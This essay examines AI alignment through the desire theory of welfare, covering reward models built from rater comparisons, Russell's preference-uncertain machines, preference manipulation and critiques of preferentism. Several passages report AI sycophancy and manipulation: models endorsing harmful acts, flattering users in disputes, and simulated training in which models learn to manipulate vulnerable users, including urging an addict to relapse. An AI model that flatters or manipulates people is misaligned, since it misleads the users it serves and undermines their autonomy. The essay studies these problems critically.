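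A desire theorist could even accept Darwall's proposal and add that what one should want for people, out of care, is that they get what they want. The sister would then want the wife's desires satisfied because she cares about the wife. According to premise 3, by contrast, the wife matters only because satisfaction occurs in her.

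## AI systems that infer and satisfy preferences

Someone who wants to help the deferential wife can talk to her and watch how she lives, but a company that builds an AI assistant has to serve millions of people it will never meet, and it can't specify in advance what each of them would consider a good answer. Developers therefore collect people's choices between answers and train the assistant to write the kind people chose. This is one method in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Alignment researchers often treat those values as preferences, and some of their colleagues object for reasons close to the resource charge.

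### Learning from comparisons

Suppose Vera, who has misheard a vowel for eleven years, asks an assistant to check some entries for her dictionary. One possible answer praises her ear, and another tells her that the vowel is wrong. The developer shows pairs like this to raters, who pick the answer they think is better. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a number, *r*, so that differences between the numbers predict the raters' choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is:

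P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If both answers have the same reward, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of picking either one. If 73 per cent of raters pick the praise, the reward model has to score it about 1 point higher than the correction, because 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) is about 0.73. If 90 per cent picked it, the gap would be about 2.2 points.

The formula comes from a theory of choice that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. The theory assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose what has more utility for them but sometimes make mistakes. The chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With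 two options and β = 1, this gives the formula above.

On that theory, the 27 per cent who chose the correction made a mistake. But they may have badly wanted frankness, while the other 73 per cent hardly cared. The reward gap would still be 1, because each rater reports only which answer is better, not by how much. We therefore can't use the gap to separate how many people want something from how strongly they want it, and most desire theorists would need to make that distinction.

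Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for departing from the way it wrote before. Suppose it was originally as likely to praise Vera as to correct her. If the penalty has weight *k*, the best policy multiplies the odds of praise by exp(1/*k*). With *k* = 1, the assistant praises her 73 per cent of the time, as often as the raters chose praise. With *k* = 0.25, it corrects her only 2 per cent of the time, although more than a quarter of the raters wanted the correction.

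### Approval and the wanted state

Suppose Vera wants her dictionary to record a vowel correctly, and an AI assistant praises her. If she rates the answer highly, she has felt satisfaction, but her desire about the vowel is no closer to being satisfied. Desire theorists therefore have as much reason as anyone to object to a system that pursues high ratings. Such a system is more like Nozick's experience machine than like a theory that counts a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants actually happens.

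In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different kind of machine, whose only aim is to realise people's preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. Russell's "preferences" are about how the future goes and cover anything a person might care about. Vera's rating of an answer would be one piece of evidence among many. She also checks her entries against old recordings and worries about mistakes, which suggests that she wants the vowel to be right. The machine would then have a reason to correct her even if she would enjoy praise more.

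A machine that is uncertain what people want also has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it could change the vowel in every entry at once. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to Vera wanting the change, which would then have a value of 10 for her, and a 40 per cent probability to her not wanting it, which would give it a value of −10. The average value of going ahead is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. If the machine asks first and acts only when she agrees, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking remains better as long as Vera gives the wrong answer less than 40 per cent of the time. If the machine were certain of her wishes, it would gain nothing by asking.

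Russell's proposal has the right aim by a desire theorist's standards, but inferring preferences from behaviour is difficult. Vera's checking might show that she cares about the vowel, or only that she is anxious and would be happier if she checked less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result from 2018 by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that even if a machine favours simple explanations, behaviour alone can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act so as to *frustrate* their preferences. The machine's designers therefore have to supply some assumptions about how people reason and where they go wrong.

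### Whether people prefer flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common it is in 11 language models, using three sets of material. The first set was general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done in 39 per cent of these cases, and the models' average was 47 per cent higher, which appears to mean percentage points. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases. The third set was statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deception, and the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

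One writer on the forum had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o blamed the park and praised the writer's intention to clean up.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which the Reddit voters had blamed the narrator. They read an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the voters, and responded as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic answers changed people's average responses on scales from 1 to 7.

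| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9 per cent higher | 9 per cent higher |

People who received the sycophantic answers also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the paper in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that people who received sycophantic answers were less willing to repair the relationship. Giving the answer in a neutral tone didn't weaken the effect, and neither did telling people it came from an AI.

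These results don't quite show that users prefer answers that serve them worse. Each participant received only one kind of answer, so nobody chose between flattery and frankness. In the imagined disputes, the voters had blamed the narrator, which is some reason to think the flattering answer was misleading. But nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not what happened to their friendships.

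An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart comes closer to answering the question. Lee (2026) describes it in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them". Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

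So people did not learn most from the conversations they enjoyed most, at least by their own account. Whether flattery served them worse depends on what they wanted. Someone who wants to know whether she owes her brother an apology doesn't get what she wants from a chatbot that would have taken her side whatever she had done. If she had known this, she would probably have rated its answer lower. But someone who only wants comfort after a bad day may get it. A desire theorist can explain both cases, but a company can't distinguish them by looking only at the ratings.

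### Systems that can change what people want

A system that interacts with the same person for months can also influence what she asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why this may happen even when the system serves her current requests well. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant earns an average daily reward of 9 when a user wants recipes or small talk, but only 5 when she wants criticism of her novel, because good criticism is harder to give. If she asks for criticism for 100 days, the total is 500. If the assistant spends the first ten days discouraging her from writing, and she asks for recipes for the remaining 90, the total is (10 × 5) + (90 × 9) = 860. A system that maximises total reward therefore has an incentive to talk her out of writing the novel.

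Ann's pill had the same advantage over cleaning the river, but here nobody has to intend the change. The developer may only have wanted an assistant that does each task well.

Researchers had studied this problem in simulations before 2025. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2022 that a recommender system trained to keep simulated users engaged over a long period could learn to shift their tastes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. One model encouraged a simulated recovering addict to take drugs again. Simulations can show that a training method rewards manipulation, but not how often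 deployed systems manipulate people.

It is hard to say what a system should aim at instead. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other colleagues compared eight answers. Some, for example, use a person's initial preferences, while others use the preferences she has at each moment. They found that every answer either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious to be useful. Desire theorists had much the same trouble deciding which of Ann's desires should count.

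Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest avoiding the comparison. Their system would rank outcomes only when the user makes the same sequence of requests in each. It would try to give good criticism on the days she wants criticism, but it would have no preference between 100 days of criticism and ten days of criticism followed by 90 of recipes. That removes the incentive to talk her out of writing. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale. A system that is neutral about changing her mind also has no reason to avoid changing it by accident.

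### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these problems come from a wider outlook, which they call preferentism. They describe it as a cluster of four theses, of which most approaches to alignment assume at least two:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
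3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

They dispute the account of behaviour, arguing that people's mistakes are systematic and not just noise, and that people sometimes have no preference to discover. For example, a woman choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not think them equally good. If she thought them equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make her prefer it, but it may not. A utility function gives each option a number, so it can represent only a preference or a tie.

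Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. If Vera picks the frank answer, she may have done so because it was honest or because it was short. An observer can't tell which from the choice alone, so the choice is a poor guide to what she will want next time. They would instead model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another where she can, and then decides.

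The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. Following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It is still controversial whether an agent that could commit itself in advance would keep such gaps. Their other objection, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that expected utility theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences but not which preferences are worth having.

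A person's preferences vary with her situation and with what the people around her want, and they change over time, sometimes without her having learned anything. This is a problem for the thesis about serving one person, which depends on her preferences being stable enough to aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a system should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants or claim to know the best answer to a hard choice. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, leaves her free to revise them, and doesn't manipulate her. It also refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

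They point out that training from comparisons already works partly this way. Developers usually ask raters how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, not what they would like for themselves, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. This is fair, but the problem with Vera's vowel remains. If 73 per cent of raters mistake praise for help, the system will learn a mistaken standard of helpfulness.

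The thesis about serving many people draws on Harsanyi's argument that a moral ranking must add up individual utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that what people tell a developer may not be the kind of preference Harsanyi had in mind. Most users might say they would enjoy an assistant that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a single system serving everyone's combined preferences would require an impossible calculation and concentrate a great deal of power. They would prefer many systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated. These norms might, for instance, give copyright holders a veto.

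When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they *would* agree to, which invites Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract doesn't bind anyone. They have a better answer for systems that hardly affect outsiders, since people who disagree can each use their own system. The difficult cases are systems that can seriously harm people who never agreed to any such norms.

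### How widespread preferentism is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far AI alignment research relies on preferences. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that discussed values more than in passing. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

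The review found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. Some 91 per cent didn't say which people's values they meant. Fifty-three per cent treated values as static, and only 3 per cent described them in the social setting in which people hold them.

These figures vary in reliability. The review's text gives the overall agreement between readers as about 85 per cent, but the rates listed for individual questions average only 70 per cent. Readers agreed on 86 per cent of their answers about preferences and 84 per cent about utility, but only 51 per cent about whether values are static, so that last result is unreliable. The choice of papers also favours the main finding, because three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback.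 The review is therefore good evidence that this tradition treats values as preferences, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole, and it doesn't cover work after 2024.

### The preferentist's reply

A preferentist can accept much of this criticism and keep the theory, because people can have preferences about anything. Vera wants her dictionary to be worth the effort, Hannah wants to serve God, and almost everyone wants to make their own decisions without being manipulated. A system that satisfied these preferences would correct Vera's vowel and leave Hannah's faith alone. If people want meaning and autonomy, the system has to secure those too.

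According to this reply, many of the defects come from the crude ways engineers record preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They note that a step-by-step reward can't easily express the desire to keep a promise, but a utility function over whole histories can. They also list mathematical tools that represent gaps in preferences instead of filling them. The good assistant they describe still has to learn what each user wants. Even its standards get their authority from people's agreement, and people will presumably agree to standards they want assistants to meet.

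This is a good defence of the desire theory of welfare, but it is less helpful to someone designing a machine. Suppose a user wants an assistant to choose her friends, write her messages and form her opinions. If she wants this more than anything else, and would still want it if fully informed, a system that only satisfies preferences should comply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant gives the system a reason to hand some decisions back to her. The preferentist can reply that she probably has other desires that such dependence would frustrate, and this will usually be true. In the remaining cases, the user is much like the deferential wife, and whoever sets the assistant's standards has to explain why those standards should override her wishes.

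Counting autonomy as one preference among others also creates a problem. If Hannah's desire to form her own beliefs has a strength of 6, and manipulating her would satisfy other desires with a total strength of 7, then on this view the system should manipulate her. But people who care about autonomy usually think of it as a limit on what others may do for their benefit. The preferentist can reply that Hannah also has a preference about how the system should treat her autonomy, and that the system should respect it. This gives the right result, but only because one of her preferences now governs how the system may satisfy the rest, and adding up the strengths of her preferences would not justify giving it that role.

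### Richer descriptions of value

Some recent proposals would give AI systems more information about why people want things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, argues that preference orderings and utility functions can't reliably distinguish a person's lasting values from passing wants or represent goods that people share. They see similar weaknesses in unstructured text, such as a written list of principles. They propose "thick models of value", which would give values and norms an explicit structure so that a system could reason about them and apply them in new situations. They would also use these models to design institutions, because an AI system that perfectly serves a company's goals can still do harm if those goals are bad.

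The term "thick value" comes from a distinction in ethics between thin concepts, such as "good", and thick ones, such as "cruel", which both describe and judge an action. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) explains that, for Edelman and colleagues, a thick value comes with information about why it deserves to guide behaviour. A system that relies on thin values may treat wants that come from addiction or manipulation as equal to any others.

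A thin record of Vera's preferences might show that she prefers frank answers to flattering ones by 1.2. A thick one might describe her as wanting her work to be accurate because the nine speakers and their grandchildren will depend on it. From the thick record, an assistant can infer that it should mention an error in a footnote she didn't ask about, and that it shouldn't bother her with frank remarks about her handwriting. A desire theorist can welcome the thick record, since it is a better account of what Vera wants.

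She may object to the further requirement that a value be justified. If a system helps Vera with her dictionary but treats the grass-counter's devotion to his lawns as a passing want, somebody has decided that lexicography is worth more. Edelman and colleagues say their approach doesn't impose a particular vision of how people should live. They could keep that promise more easily if the system checked only whether a want was lasting and free of manipulation. But the grass-counter's want would pass that test, so the test would not show which pursuits are worth a person's devotion.

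Li worries that letting communities work out the values AI systems should follow could make existing inequalities worse, because some communities have more time and better institutions for such discussions than others.

### Choosing an assistant's principles behind a veil

If AI systems should follow standards that people agree on, the method of reaching agreement matters. Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues tested one such method in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees. Some members had fields full of trees and others had very few. The assistant could either increase the group's total harvest by mostly helping those with the best fields, or help the worst off.

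Some participants knew which field they would have, and others chose without knowing. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics explained this well, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. They were also more likely to keep that choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

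This is some evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness and not just about their own chances. Harsanyi's observer would have chosen the principle with the largest total harvest, since she would expect more wood from it on average. But the experiment differed greatly from Rawls's original position. The participants knew their own values, the stakes were small, and they had only two principles to choose from, neither of which concerned liberty. We can't infer from their answers what people would want from an assistant that gives advice about a marriage or a religion.

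The study complicates the contrast between preferences and principles. Participants expressed a preference in both conditions, but those formed behind the veil were better suited to deciding how an assistant should treat a group. A preferentist can use that finding as easily as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can, provided she admits that the circumstances in which people form a preference affect how much authority it should have.

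### What developers say about well-being

Developers no longer describe approval as their goal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. That August, it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. Doing what one came for is closer to a desire theorist's idea of satisfaction than a thumbs-up is.

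ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that when the *Science* paper appeared in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't comment on it directly but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Such work can help. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not merely to agree led to 73.8 per cent fewer answers that endorsed delusions. But Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy much, because it keeps people coming back. Hall and Hart's finding that an ordinary chatbot still resembled the validating one lends that worry some support.

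Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them to consider a person's immediate request, the goals behind it, her autonomy and her long-term well-being. Under it, people may rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection, which is a test of informed preference. To apply this test to Vera, a developer would need to know what she thinks of the praise after finding the mistake in her vowel. A rating she gives as soon as she reads the answer can't provide that information.
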